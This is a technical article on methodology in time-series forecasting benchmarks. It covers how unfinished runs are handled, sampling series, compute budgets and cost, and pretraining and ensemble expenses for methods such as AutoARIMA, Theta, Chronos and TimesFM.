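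When timeouts cluster in one kind of data, they distort the score for that kind much more than the overall score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them hourly, and AutoARIMA's true skill is 22.1% on every kind of data. If it times out on ten of the hourly tasks, its overall score falls only to 20.1%, but its hourly score falls to 11.7%. Readers might mistake its slowness on hourly data for inaccuracy.

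Dropping the unfinished tasks can bias the score in the opposite direction. In the 2024 *GIFT-Eval* results, AutoARIMA's CRPS averaged 0.811 times seasonal naive's over all 97 cases. On the 20 cases from cloud computing, where it did worst, the average was 0.924. If AutoARIMA had timed out on those 20, substituting seasonal naive's results would have raised its overall average to 0.826. Dropping the 20 cases would have lowered the average to 0.781, making AutoARIMA look better than if it had finished them.

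Removing methods as well as datasets loses even more information. For their main ranking, which covered 33 datasets, Sreedhara and Vanschoren dropped five that lacked results for some methods. They also left out AutoARIMA, Theta, Prophet and a method based on seasonal decomposition because each had failed on many datasets. One of the dropped datasets was M4's monthly collection, the largest in M4. Theta had finished it within the hour and beaten AutoGluon, with a sMAPE of 12.8% against 13.8% and a MASE of 0.96 against 1.06.

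Omitting AutoARIMA probably did not change the study's main finding, that AutoGluon was the most accurate overall. AutoARIMA finished on 22 datasets, and AutoGluon with a one-hour limit had a lower sMAPE on 19 of them. AutoGluon also came first in a later sMAPE ranking that included AutoARIMA and Theta but covered only 17 datasets. The main ranking left out both methods, although AutoGluon had them among its candidate models.

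Readers can make these checks because the paper lists every timeout and explains why methods were left out. When authors omit a slow baseline without mentioning it, the table looks complete, and readers cannot tell whether the best remaining classical method is much weaker than the missing one.

### Shortened histories and capped seasonal periods

Organisers can prevent many timeouts by giving statistical models less data. A limit of 1,000 observations hardly affects monthly series, since it covers 83 years. But it covers only 2.7 years of daily data, six weeks of hourly data, three and a half days of five-minute data and less than 17 hours of one-minute data.

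On the six *fev-bench* tasks with one-minute data, the statistical models therefore always get less than a full day of history. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 observations, or 5.7 days, and TimesFM-2.5 up to 16,000, or 11 days. The series in these tasks are about 16,400 observations long, so the pretrained models can use much more history. The statistical models can also be the ones that get more history. In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu and colleagues gave the first version of TimesFM only 512 observations, the maximum used in its training, and the statistical models up to 1,000.

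The *fev-bench* cap of 200 on the seasonal period also prevents AutoARIMA, AutoETS, Theta and the statistical ensemble from modelling a daily cycle on the 13 tasks with five-minute or one-minute data. A day has 288 five-minute intervals and 1,440 one-minute intervals. The cap does not apply to seasonal naive, which can still repeat the previous day's values. Where the daily pattern is strong, AutoARIMA could therefore score worse if it finishes than if it times out and receives seasonal naive's score.

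Counting failures does not reveal either problem, because a model that runs on shortened data counts as finished. The loss of accuracy also differs between methods, as it did when Ebrahim and colleagues shortened the M4 series. An evaluator can measure this loss by fitting a few hundred series at both full and shortened length.

A forecast from shortened data is better than none, and evaluators make similar adjustments for neural models. When the Crossformer network ran out of memory on weather data with 21 variables, Aksu and colleagues restricted it to a smaller version. Shchur and colleagues reduced the batch size of the pretrained model Toto for the same reason. A smaller network or a shorter history can change the forecasts, but a smaller batch size normally does not.

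### Is seasonal naive a fair substitute?

The main argument for substitution is that a forecast that arrives after the deadline is useless to the person who needed it, so a benchmark meant to guide users should penalise the delay. If organisers ignored failures, a developer could also improve a model's average score by letting it crash on difficult data.

Substitution also keeps the scores comparable, a point Shchur and colleagues make about leakage that applies equally to timeouts. If organisers drop a task only for the model that failed, the models' averages cover different tasks. Dropping it for every model avoids this, but then each new submission that fails on a task shrinks the benchmark for all the others.

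Substituting seasonal naive's score when a method times out combines speed and accuracy in a single number, and the organisers' hardware and deadline determine how much each counts. With a six-hour limit, a method that runs one minute over gets seasonal naive's score instead of its own, however accurate its forecasts are. AutoARIMA exceeded the limit on 30,000 series, but a company with 50 series may never come near it. The substituted score is misleading for that company, because AutoARIMA would finish in minutes or less.

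Most sensible users who found AutoARIMA too slow would try a faster fitted method before seasonal naive. When a benchmark substitutes seasonal naive for the unfinished runs, AutoARIMA's score therefore also reflects an unusually poor choice of fallback.

*fev-bench* uses a stronger substitute than seasonal naive when a pretrained model's training data overlap with a task. It replaces the model's result on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an earlier pretrained model with an overall skill score of 38.9%. Moirai-2.0 has 28 such tasks and a reported skill score of 39.3%. If those tasks resemble the rest, using seasonal naive's score instead would have lowered Moirai-2.0's skill score to about 30%.

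It makes sense to treat the two cases differently because a model with leaked data still produces a forecast, while a model that times out produces none. A harsh penalty for leakage would also discourage developers from disclosing the overlap. Even so, the nine-point difference for Moirai-2.0 shows how much the choice of substitute can affect a score when the substitute covers a quarter of the tasks.

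### Better ways to handle unfinished runs

Evaluators should report how many tasks each method failed on, which ones and why, because different failures need different remedies. Theta produced no forecast on 18 of Sreedhara and Vanschoren's 38 datasets, and they attribute its difficulties to zeros and negative values in the data. Switching off the seasonal adjustment helped, whereas more time would not have.

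The count should include partial substitutions. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues use seasonal naive forecasts for test windows that have too little data to train a network, so a task can contain substituted forecasts without failing completely.

Evaluators can report the full score together with a second score, computed only on the tasks that every method finished. The second score compares all methods on the same data, and the substitute does not affect it. It covers only the tasks that need less compute, so evaluators should not report it alone. Readers can also use a range like the one calculated for AutoARIMA, from 19.1% to 23.5%, to see whether the missing tasks could change a ranking.

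For the full score, a faster fitted method is often a better substitute than seasonal naive. Theta is a natural candidate because it needs little compute. AutoTheta finished all 100 *fev-bench* tasks within the limit. It also finished every dataset in a set of 15 from Chronos, where AutoARIMA failed on five. But using Theta's results for those five would have reduced AutoARIMA's overall improvement on seasonal naive from 12.4% to 10.7%. Theta's loss was a third lower than seasonal naive's on M4's monthly series, but almost twice seasonal naive's on electricity use recorded every 15 minutes.

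The *GIFT-Eval* results show a similar split. Theta's CRPS was half of seasonal naive's on sales data but 2.3 times seasonal naive's on energy data. Organisers should therefore choose the substitute separately for each kind of data, for instance by testing Theta and seasonal naive at an earlier forecast origin. They need to fix the rule before they see any test scores, so that they cannot pick whichever substitute favours their preferred model.

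It is also better to substitute series by series, as the TACTiS paper did, but with a stronger fallback than ARMA(1,1). If AutoARIMA finishes on 990 of 1,000 series, the evaluator can keep those forecasts, use the fallback for the other ten, and report that it supplied 1% of the forecasts.

Finally, evaluators should show how much the result depends on the time limit. Sreedhara and Vanschoren raised theirs from one hour to four, and AutoARIMA and Prophet still produced no results for most of the datasets where they had timed out. Evaluators don't need to rerun everything for each limit if the software records the time taken by each series. They can run the fits once under the longest limit, then calculate the score for any shorter one by replacing the forecasts that would have come too late. If a collection is too large to finish under any reasonable limit, fitting a random sample of its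 series would at least estimate AutoARIMA's own accuracy, which a substituted score does not measure.

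## Can a sample of the series stand in for the whole collection?

A random sample can usually stand in for the whole collection when the baseline fits one model per series. The fits are independent, so running AutoARIMA on 1,000 of 100,000 series gives exactly the same forecasts for those 1,000 as a full run would. On monthly data, the sample takes about 40 minutes on one core instead of 66 hours.

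A global model learns from the whole collection, so training it on the sample alone would put it at a disadvantage. The evaluator trains it on every series, draws a random sample, runs the slow baseline on the sampled series, and scores every method on those series. Boosted trees and other global baselines also need to be trained on the full collection.

### How many series are enough?

Let $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ be the MASE of two methods on series $i$, and let $d_i=e_i^A-e_i^B$. The average of $d_i$ over a sample of $n$ series estimates the average over all $N$, with standard error

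$$\text{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1-\frac nN},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The second square root is the finite-population correction, which falls to zero when the sample includes every series. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors either way. To get a margin of $E$, the evaluator needs

$$n=\frac{n_0}{1+n_0/N},\qquad n_0=\left(\frac{1.96\,s_d}{E}\right)^2.$$

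With $s_d=0.5$, a margin of 0.05 requires about 384 series from a very large collection, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 9,600.

| Series in the collection | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.02 | Margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 706 | 906 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 1,936 | 4,899 |
| 100,000 | 383 | 2,345 | 8,762 |
| Very large | 384 | 2,401 | 9,604 |

AutoARIMA would take about 15 minutes on one core to fit 384 monthly series and 6.3 hours to fit 9,604. Sampling from a collection of 1,000 series saves little time at the smaller margins of error.

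With 384 series, the margin is 0.05, but a true difference of 0.05 is statistically significant only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the evaluator replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.8, which gives 784 series. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation. Ebrahim and colleagues had 200 simulated series in each scenario, and the standard error of the difference between TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA was typically 2.1% of AutoARIMA's error. They concluded that they would probably miss differences smaller than about 6%.

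The formula uses the spread of the differences, which is usually much smaller than the spread of the errors themselves. If the two methods' errors have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$s_d^2=s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_As_B.$$

Some series are hard for every method, so $\rho$ is usually positive. With standard deviations of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.75, $s_d$ is 0.5. If each method were tested on a separate sample, each sample would need four times as many series to reach the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same result for language-model tests and recommends paired comparisons wherever possible.

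Pairing gives a similar gain in precision on the simulated series. The standard error of a single method's mean was typically 3.2%, so the difference between two independent means would have had a standard error of about 4.5%, compared with 2.1% when both methods were scored on the same series. An evaluator loses this gain by comparing AutoARIMA's score on a sample with a network's published average for the whole collection.

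Methods that need little compute can improve the estimate further because they can run on every series. Suppose Theta has an average MASE of 0.96 on the full collection and 1.00 on the sample, while AutoARIMA scores 0.93 on the sample. The sample was evidently harder than average. Adding the sampled difference of −0.07 to Theta's full-collection score gives an estimate of 0.89 for AutoARIMA on the whole collection. The uncertainty of this estimate depends only on how much the difference between the two methods varies across series.

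### Sampling by frequency, length and subject

A simple random sample can miss small groups. M4 has 414 hourly series among its 100,000, so a sample of 384 has a one-in-five chance of containing none. Subject groups can also be small. According to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022), the smallest one among the 48,000 monthly series has 277 members, so a sample of 1,000 monthly series would include about six of them.

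Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a set number of series from each group. The evaluator then weights each group's average difference $\bar d_g$ by its share of the collection:

$$\bar d=\sum_g\frac{N_g}{N}\,\bar d_g,\qquad \text{SE}^2=\sum_g\left(\frac{N_g}{N}\right)^2\frac{s_g^2}{n_g}\left(1-\frac{n_g}{N_g}\right).$$

The weights matter when the sample deliberately oversamples a small group. Suppose an evaluator samples 200 hourly series and 800 others from M4, and finds a difference of 0.30 on the hourly series and 0.02 on the rest. The unweighted average is 0.076. The weighted average, which estimates the result for the whole collection, is 0.021.

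If only the overall average matters, the most efficient allocation makes $n_g$ proportional to $N_gs_g/\sqrt{c_g}$, where $c_g$ is the time per series. This allocation samples more series from large and variable groups and fewer from slow ones. An eight-week hourly series with a weekly cycle takes an estimated 2,100 times as long as a monthly one. With equal variability, the evaluator would sample hourly series at about a forty-sixth of the monthly rate. The sample would then include almost no hourly series, so an evaluator who wants to report hourly results separately needs to set a minimum for that group.

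### What happened with a sample of M4

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 and the classical methods on 1,000 of M4's 48,000 monthly series. They also scored the published forecasts of M4's ten best entries. Those forecasts exist for every series, so they provide a rare check on the sample. The scores matched the published results on all 48,000 series, but on the sample the entries' overall weighted averages (OWA) differed from their published monthly values by up to 0.03. The gaps between the entries were no larger than this, with the best four scoring 0.831, 0.841, 0.848 and 0.849.

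Sampling did not shift every method's score equally, and it reversed the order of the competition's top two methods. On the full monthly set, *FFORMPP* (2019) lists a MASE of 0.88 for the winner and 0.89 for the runner-up. On the sample of 1,000 series, the winner scored 0.907 and the runner-up 0.889. A rank test on the sample could not separate the best of 22 methods from nine others, so reporting only the order of the scores would have overstated what the sample can show.

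The shift may come from chance or from the exclusion of short series. Ebrahim and colleagues sampled only from the 32,581 series with at least 120 observations, which excluded the other 15,419. The sampled series had a median length of 281 observations, compared with 202 for all monthly series. Scoring the published entries on all 32,581 eligible series would separate the two causes, because any remaining gap from the full results would come from the exclusion.

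Reweighting the sample to match the lengths of the eligible series changed TimesFM-3's OWA only from 0.862 to 0.861, so the sample represented those series well in length. But reweighting cannot account for series that had no chance of selection. Ebrahim and colleagues used shortened histories as a substitute for them, although a long series cut short may behave differently from one that has only just begun.

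Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, applied nearly the opposite filter to the same 48,000 series. He kept only those with at most 240 observations, reasoning that businesses often have little usable history, and sampled from the remaining 28,820. The sampled series averaged about 128 observations, compared with 216 for the full set, and had weaker seasonality. Häußer limits his conclusions to the filtered series. Although both studies tested methods on "M4 monthly", their results apply to different populations, and larger samples would not remove this difference.

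### Extreme errors and related series

The sample-size formula works poorly when a few series have very large errors. Häußer tested an echo state network, a small neural network in which most connections are random and only the output layer is trained. He ran it with 30 random seeds on the same 2,400 monthly series. With one seed, a single series had a MASE of 60.4, whereas the largest error with any other seed was 8.5. That series raised the seed's mean MASE by about 0.025, enough to rank the seed last even though its median error was typical.

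A random sample of 384 of those 2,400 series would have had an 84% chance of missing the extreme one. A sample without it would have had a small standard deviation and a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Including it would have raised the sample mean by about 0.15, three times the intended margin of 0.05.

Medians and rank tests are less sensitive to such errors, but they don't measure average error. Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with seasonal naive on simulated intermittent demand. TimesFM-3 was clearly better at every series length in a t-test, which compares means, but a signed-rank test showed no difference. TimesFM-3 was slightly worse on 65% to 72% of the series, while seasonal naive failed badly on a minority. The mean is more useful to a user for whom every unit of error matters, and the median to one who wants to know what happens on a typical series. Reporting both,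 together with the largest errors, lets readers see when a few series determine the result.

Forecast errors on related series tend to move together, as when products in one shop share its holidays and closures. A simple random sample still gives an unbiased estimate of the average for that collection, but the correlation matters when the evaluator wants to generalise to other shops or years. The finite-population correction then no longer applies, because even the full collection is only a sample of the shops and years the claim covers.

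If an evaluator samples $k$ series from each group and their differences have correlation $r$ within a group, the variance of the average rises by a factor of roughly

$$1+(k-1)r.$$

With 100 series from each of ten shops and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the 1,000 series carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Repeated forecasts of one series are related too. Ebrahim and colleagues produced 2,932 forecasts from their 1,000 M4 series, using up to three origins per series, but averaged the errors within each series and treated the series as the independent units.

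### Fixing the sample in advance

An evaluator who redraws the sample after seeing the scores can eventually find one that favours the preferred model. If two methods are equally accurate, each fresh sample has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant win for the new one, and the chance of at least one such win in 20 samples is 40%. Adding series until the result becomes significant causes the same problem. The evaluator should fix the random seed, sample size, exclusions and main error measure before scoring anything. They can estimate $s_d$ from a pilot at an earlier forecast origin, without using the test period.

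Häußer fixed the seed, published the identifiers of the selected series, and drew two separate samples. He chose the network's settings on the first and compared it with other methods on the second. This separation matters, as the first sample illustrates, because the random seed used to choose the monthly settings later had the lowest mean MASE of all 30 seeds on the same series. Häußer warns against treating this as evidence that the seed is better, because the settings had been selected to work well with it.

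### Fewer origins, shorter histories and fewer tasks

Using fewer forecast origins also saves time, but it removes information that extra series cannot replace. Suppose one method's advantage varies between series with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, between origins with $\sigma_o$, and otherwise at random with $\sigma_e$. With $n$ series and $K$ independent origins, the variance of the average difference is approximately

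$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_o^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nK}.$$

With $\sigma_s=0.4$, $\sigma_o=0.03$ and $\sigma_e=0.3$, testing 5,000 series at one origin gives a standard error of 0.031, nearly all of it from the choice of origin. Testing 1,000 series at five origins requires the same number of forecasts but lowers the standard error to 0.019. On the M4 sample, the mean of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA beat TimesFM-3 by 0.007 MASE across up to three origins but tied with it at the last origin.

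Shortening the histories changes the forecasts. On shortened M4 series, AutoARIMA lost accuracy but Theta did not. Testing on more shortened series would only give a more precise estimate of AutoARIMA's reduced accuracy. Sampling series avoids this problem because each sampled series keeps its full history.

Benchmark organisers can also drop whole tasks. Shchur and colleagues offer *fev-bench-mini*, 20 of the 100 *fev-bench* tasks, for quick tests during model development. They chose the tasks to preserve the variety of the full benchmark and report that the overall ranking and scores align with those from all 100 tasks. The strongest model is the same in both, but the scores of lower-ranked models shift considerably.

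| Model | Skill score, 100 tasks | Skill score, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 51.1% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 43.4% |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 47.6% |
| PatchTST | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepAR | 29.1% | 30.9% |
| AutoARIMA | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.7% | 28.1% |
| AutoETS | −26.8% | −9.4% |

AutoARIMA is 7.8 percentage points behind the neural network DeepAR on the full benchmark but half a point ahead on the 20-task subset. Someone comparing classical and neural methods could reach a different conclusion if they used only the subset. The subset also leaves out the largest collections, such as M5 with 30,490 series. The largest collection it includes has 1,115.

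Even a random choice of 20 tasks would make the uncertainty about 2.2 times as large as with all 100. Shchur and colleagues measure how much a comparison depends on the mix of tasks by bootstrapping the full benchmark. They draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the scores, repeat this 1,000 times, and report the middle 95% of the results. By this test, Chronos-2 is clearly ahead of the other models, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are too close to separate.

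Choosing varied tasks may work better than choosing at random. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), a method that repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen preserved model rankings better than random subsets did, but the time-series evidence comes from classification, not forecasting. When a few huge collections account for most of the computation, keeping every task and sampling series within the large ones loses much less information than dropping whole tasks.

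Averaging a collection into a single series is the most drastic reduction. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) did this for the multi-series collections among its 30 datasets. For M4's monthly data, it took up to 100 series, dropped the shortest quarter, cut the rest to a common length, standardised them and averaged them into one series of 78 observations. If the noise in about 75 series is independent, averaging reduces its standard deviation to 12% of the original. Averaging also removes most of the patterns specific to individual series. Accuracy on the averaged series therefore shows how well a method forecasts a smooth aggregate, but little about how well it forecasts the 48,000 separate series.

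### How the choice of datasets changes the winner

Randomly sampling series within a dataset does not correct for the choice of dataset. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods by sMAPE on different subsets of 13 benchmark datasets. The methods ranged from seasonal naive, ARIMA and ETS to neural networks such as N-HiTS and Informer. Papers introducing new neural models typically use three to six datasets.

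If four datasets were chosen to favor a particular method, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

N-HiTS and ETS had the best median ranks across all datasets, and ETS's ranks varied less. Informer and the temporal convolutional network (TCN) ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Careful selection of datasets could still put Informer first on five and TCN first on six.

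These percentages describe what an author could achieve by searching through the subsets. There are 715 ways to choose four of the 13 datasets, and a method counts as a possible winner if it comes first in just one of them. An author who picked four at random would rank a weak method first much less often than a reader might infer from the 46%. The study still shows that a win on four datasets is weak evidence when authors chose the datasets themselves. Using every dataset in an established benchmark, or naming the datasets before running any models, removes most of their freedom to pick favorable ones.

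### When a sample cannot help

Sampling reduces the number of fits but not the time each one takes. At the estimated rate of 1.4 core-hours per eight weeks of hourly data, an eleven-year series from the Melbourne pedestrian counts would take about 100 core-hours. Fitting ten such series instead of all 66 saves processor time, but each would still occupy a core for about four days. If the software runs out of memory on a single series, sampling will not help, and the evaluator needs a different form of the model, such as regression on sine and cosine waves.

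A sample is also unreliable when a few series determine the outcome. Suppose ten of 10,000 products account for nearly all the difference between two methods. A random sample of 384 would contain none of them 68% of the time. Differences can easily be this concentrated under the weighted quantile loss, because the best-selling products dominate the total.

If past sales identify the important products, the evaluator can include all of them and sample only the rest, weighting the two groups accordingly. Rare failures are harder to plan for, because the history may not show which series will get an absurd forecast. A sample of 384 series with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 0.8%, or about 780 series in a collection of 100,000. Ruling out failures that rare requires running the method on many more series, and perhaps on all of them.

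## What is an equal compute budget, and how should time and cost be reported?

Two methods have an equal compute budget if the evaluator allows each the same amount of a chosen resource, which can be time, hardware, money or tuning attempts. The choice matters because it can determine whether the neural or the classical method appears to use less compute in the same pair of runs.

### Four kinds of budget

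Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a job to its end. It matters most to someone with a deadline, such as a shop that needs new forecasts before the morning's orders. A wall-clock limit favours whichever method runs on the larger machine. Local models gain the most from extra cores because their fits can run in parallel.

Core-hours and GPU-hours measure how much hardware a method occupies and for how long, so adding machines no longer lowers the reported figure. But a core and a GPU are very different devices, so treating their hours as equal favours models that run on GPUs. On monthly series, AutoARIMA appears to need 95 times as much computing as TimesFM-3 when counted in device-hours, but only about four times as much when both run on processor cores.

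Both kinds of hardware can be compared in money, although prices vary. Spheron, a GPU cloud provider, listed an L40S card at $0.96 an hour on 9 November 2026. At that price, TimesFM-3's 41 minutes for 100,000 monthly series would cost 66 cents. AutoETS would cost less than that if a core-hour cost under 22 cents, but AutoARIMA would only if a core-hour cost under one cent. An L40S is faster than the consumer card used for these timings, so the true thresholds are probably lower. A budget in money therefore tends to favour the quickest local methods, AutoETS and Theta, over AutoARIMA.

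A budget of tuning trials limits how many combinations of settings each method may try. A large budget favours neural networks, which have many settings that affect accuracy, while Theta has almost none. Allowing no tuning favours classical and pretrained models, which come with usable defaults.

The right measure of a compute budget depends on the claim. Wall-clock time suits a claim about meeting deadlines, and money suits a claim about what a company should run. If evaluators report the running time, the exact machine and the number of cores in use, readers can convert between measures.

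### Nixtla's test of Chronos

In 2024 Nixtla, the company that develops StatsForecast, tested Chronos, Amazon's pretrained model, against Petropoulos and Svetunkov's four-method statistical ensemble. Nixtla's *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* reports that the ensemble was 10% better than the largest Chronos model on CRPS and MASE, 11% better on sMAPE, and five times faster. The test covered twelve datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism forecasting competitions. These datasets contain about 52,300 series, including 47,000 yearly and quarterly series from M4.

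Amazon's results support the accuracy finding on these data. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) ran the same ensemble on eleven of the twelve datasets. The ensemble's weighted quantile loss was lower than the largest Chronos model's on nine of them, and its geometric mean loss was 6.5% lower.

The ensemble was better on the short yearly, quarterly and monthly series from the competitions, but Chronos was better on most of the other 16 datasets in the zero-shot benchmark, which include hourly electricity load, daily cash withdrawals and monthly sales of car parts. Chronos had the lower loss on 11 of the 15 that the ensemble finished, and the ensemble's loss was about 28% higher on average. The ensemble's set-up may explain part of this deficit, because Ansari and colleagues gave their statistical baselines a seasonal period of 24 for hourly data, which leaves out the weekly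 cycle.

The speed comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods ran on different machines. The ensemble ran on 96 virtual processors, while Chronos ran on one A10G GPU in a machine with 16 virtual processors. The table restates the result in other measures, using the ensemble's running time as one unit.

| Measure | Statistical ensemble | Largest Chronos model |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 1 | 5 |
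| Virtual processor-hours reserved | 96 | 80 |
| GPU-hours | 0 | 5 |
| Cost, if the ensemble's machine costs $p$ times as much per hour | $p$ | 5 |
| Estimated time if both used the 16-processor machine with the GPU | 6 | 5 |

The ensemble cost less to run than Chronos unless its machine cost more than five times as much per hour as the GPU machine. At twice the hourly price, it would have cost 40% as much as Chronos. But for a user who owned only the GPU machine, which had a sixth of the processors, the ensemble would have taken about six times as long, slightly longer than Chronos. This estimate assumes that the processors are similar and that the fits divide evenly among them.

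Some details of the code also slowed Chronos down. GPUs work most efficiently on many series at once, but Nixtla set the batch size to 8, although the default in its own forecasting function is 32. Each series needed 20 sample forecasts, so the GPU was already generating 160 at a time, and a larger batch may have helped less than the fourfold difference suggests. The code also pads every series to the length of the longest one in its dataset. M4's yearly series average 37 observations and the longest has 841, so most of the input for a typical yearly series was padding. Grouping series of similar length would have avoided much of this padding. The timing excluded loading the model, which favoured Chronos.

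Nixtla's headline also concerns the largest of the five Chronos models it ran, which has 710 million parameters. In Ansari and colleagues' results for the eleven shared datasets, a version with 20 million parameters had a loss only about 7% higher. A user who needed faster forecasts would consider that version, just as a user of the ensemble might drop AutoARIMA. On Petropoulos and Svetunkov's laptop, AutoARIMA took 62% of the ensemble's time, so the other three methods alone would have run more than 2.5 times as fast as the full ensemble. A plot of error against running time for several versions of each method is more informative than a single pair of running times.

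Amazon released Chronos-Bolt on 26 November 2024, according to a copy of the project's news page on Ecosyste.ms. Amazon's *Chronos-Bolt (Tiny)* states that the base version is more accurate than the largest original Chronos model and over 600 times faster. An answer in the project's discussion thread *Why does Chronos-Bolt achieve significantly better results and performance compared to Chronos-T5* attributes the gain to Chronos-Bolt reading the history in blocks of 16 observations and forecasting all steps at once, as quantiles. The original reads one observation at a time and generates each sample forecast step by step.

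The gain would be smaller on Nixtla's data because M4's yearly and quarterly horizons are six and eight steps, compared with 64 in Amazon's speed test, and step-by-step generation takes longer the further ahead it goes. If the gain shrank in proportion to the horizon, Chronos-Bolt would still be 56 to 75 times faster than the model Nixtla tested, and more than ten times faster than the ensemble on 96 virtual processors. Amazon's *Chronos-2* reports over 300 forecasts per second for Chronos-Bolt's successor, on the same type of GPU that Nixtla used. At that rate, all 52,300 series would take about three minutes.

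Nixtla therefore compared two particular set-ups fairly, and its accuracy finding holds for the kinds of series it used. The fivefold speed advantage depended on the machines and the model version, and it no longer applies to users choosing between the methods today.

### Who should pay for pretraining?

For the user, a pretrained model uses compute much as a local model does. According to AutoGluon's documentation, Chronos, like ETS and ARIMA, does its heavy computation at prediction time, in proportion to the number of series.

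Pretraining is an extra cost, which Ansari and colleagues report for Chronos. They trained the largest model for 63 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, at $32.773 an hour, for a total of $2,066. The smallest took 7.7 hours and cost $252. These figures cover one training run of each model, but the research needed more runs. To test whether starting from a language model's parameters helped, they trained each of four sizes three times from random parameters and once from a language model's. At the same rates, those 16 runs cost about $12,600. They also trained one model for five times as long as usual, which adds roughly $1,300.

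Pretraining cost doesn't matter to a user deciding what to run tomorrow, because the money is already spent and the model is free to download. A company that plans to pretrain its own model has to count the full cost, including experiments. A claim that pretrained models use less computing overall needs to count a share of the pretraining cost, $P/U$, where $P$ is the total and $U$ is the number of uses. The final training run of the largest Chronos model costs $2,066, which is about $21 per use over 100 uses and about 21 cents per use over 10,000.

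Nobody knows $U$ exactly. Downloads are a poor guide, since one download may produce millions of forecasts or none, and a newer model may replace the old one within a year. It is more useful to report $P$ and calculate how many uses would repay it. If $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the user's cost with the pretrained model and $C_{\text{alt}}$ the cost of the alternative, the break-even number is

$$U^*=\frac{P}{C_{\text{alt}}-C_{\text{pre}}}.$$

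Suppose each use of a model forecasts 100,000 monthly series. At five cents per core-hour, AutoARIMA costs $3.29 per use. A pretrained model that costs 66 cents per use saves $2.63 each time, and would repay a $2,066 training run after about 790 uses. AutoETS costs only 15 cents per use, so the pretrained model never saves money compared with AutoETS, and only better forecasts can justify using it instead.

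The same accounting should apply to both families. Classical methods also took years of research and programming, but nobody counts that work when someone uses AutoARIMA. An evaluator who counts failed experiments as part of developing a pretrained model should also count the work that went into developing the classical software.

The user's time and cost include fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model a little further on the target data. Ansari and colleagues fine-tuned a small Chronos model for 1,000 steps per dataset, compared with 200,000 steps of pretraining. It moved to first place on their zero-shot benchmark, although its forecasts were no longer zero-shot. On the pretraining machine, with the same batch size, 1,000 steps would take a little over two minutes and cost about $1.30. Reporting the fine-tuned accuracy with only the zero-shot running time would hide this small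 cost.

### What an ensemble adds to the bill

Much of the reported accuracy of neural forecasters comes from averaging several networks, each of which needs its own training run. In an early example, *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) trained 50 networks of each of four types on the M3 competition data and took the median of all 200 forecasts. Combinations of networks were more accurate than most standard statistical and machine-learning models, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, but they needed much more computing time.

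Training so many networks brings quickly diminishing returns. If $n$ forecasts have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$V_n=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five networks lowers the standard deviation of the error by 4.1%, and averaging 50 lowers it by 5.0%. Going from five to 50 therefore takes ten times the training compute for a gain of less than one percentage point. Networks that differ in design usually have less correlated errors, so mixing types, as Makridakis and colleagues did, makes better use of the same number of runs.

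Zanotti measured both sides of this trade-off for averages of global models. The table covers a year of weekly retraining on the M5 data, priced at his assumed cloud computing rate of $3.50 an hour. The point error is the root mean squared scaled error, which is similar to MASE but squares the errors.

| Method | Point error | Scaled quantile loss | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.739 | 0.246 | 4.3 hours | $15 |
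| N-HiTS (network) | 0.812 | 0.267 | 6.1 hours | $21 |
| Two most accurate models, averaged | 0.741 | 0.244 | 16.6 hours | $58 |
| Five most accurate, averaged | 0.748 | 0.242 | 30.6 hours | $107 |
| Two fastest, averaged | 0.798 | 0.257 | 6.1 hours | $21 |
| Five fastest, averaged | 0.750 | 0.243 | 21.1 hours | $74 |

On M5, no average beat XGBoost's point forecasts. The two most accurate models were both boosted trees, so their errors were probably too similar to cancel. Averaging them quadrupled the cost and improved the quantile loss by less than 1%.

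Averaging worked better on VN1, the weekly sales data. An average of the two best networks had a 5% lower point error than the better one alone and used 2.3 times the computing time. Adding a random forest to an average of three networks multiplied the computing time by eight and slightly raised the error. Zanotti chose which models to average using their results over the test period, so someone choosing in advance would probably do a little worse.

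Zanotti then scaled the M5 costs up to a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, or a billion series. Retraining an ensemble weekly would cost about $2.25 million a year on average, more than three times as much as a single model. Without retraining, the ensemble would cost about $500,000. The $2.25 million works out to less than a quarter of a cent per series per year. He acknowledges that a large retailer might find the savings minor, but replies that they usually come with no loss of point accuracy.

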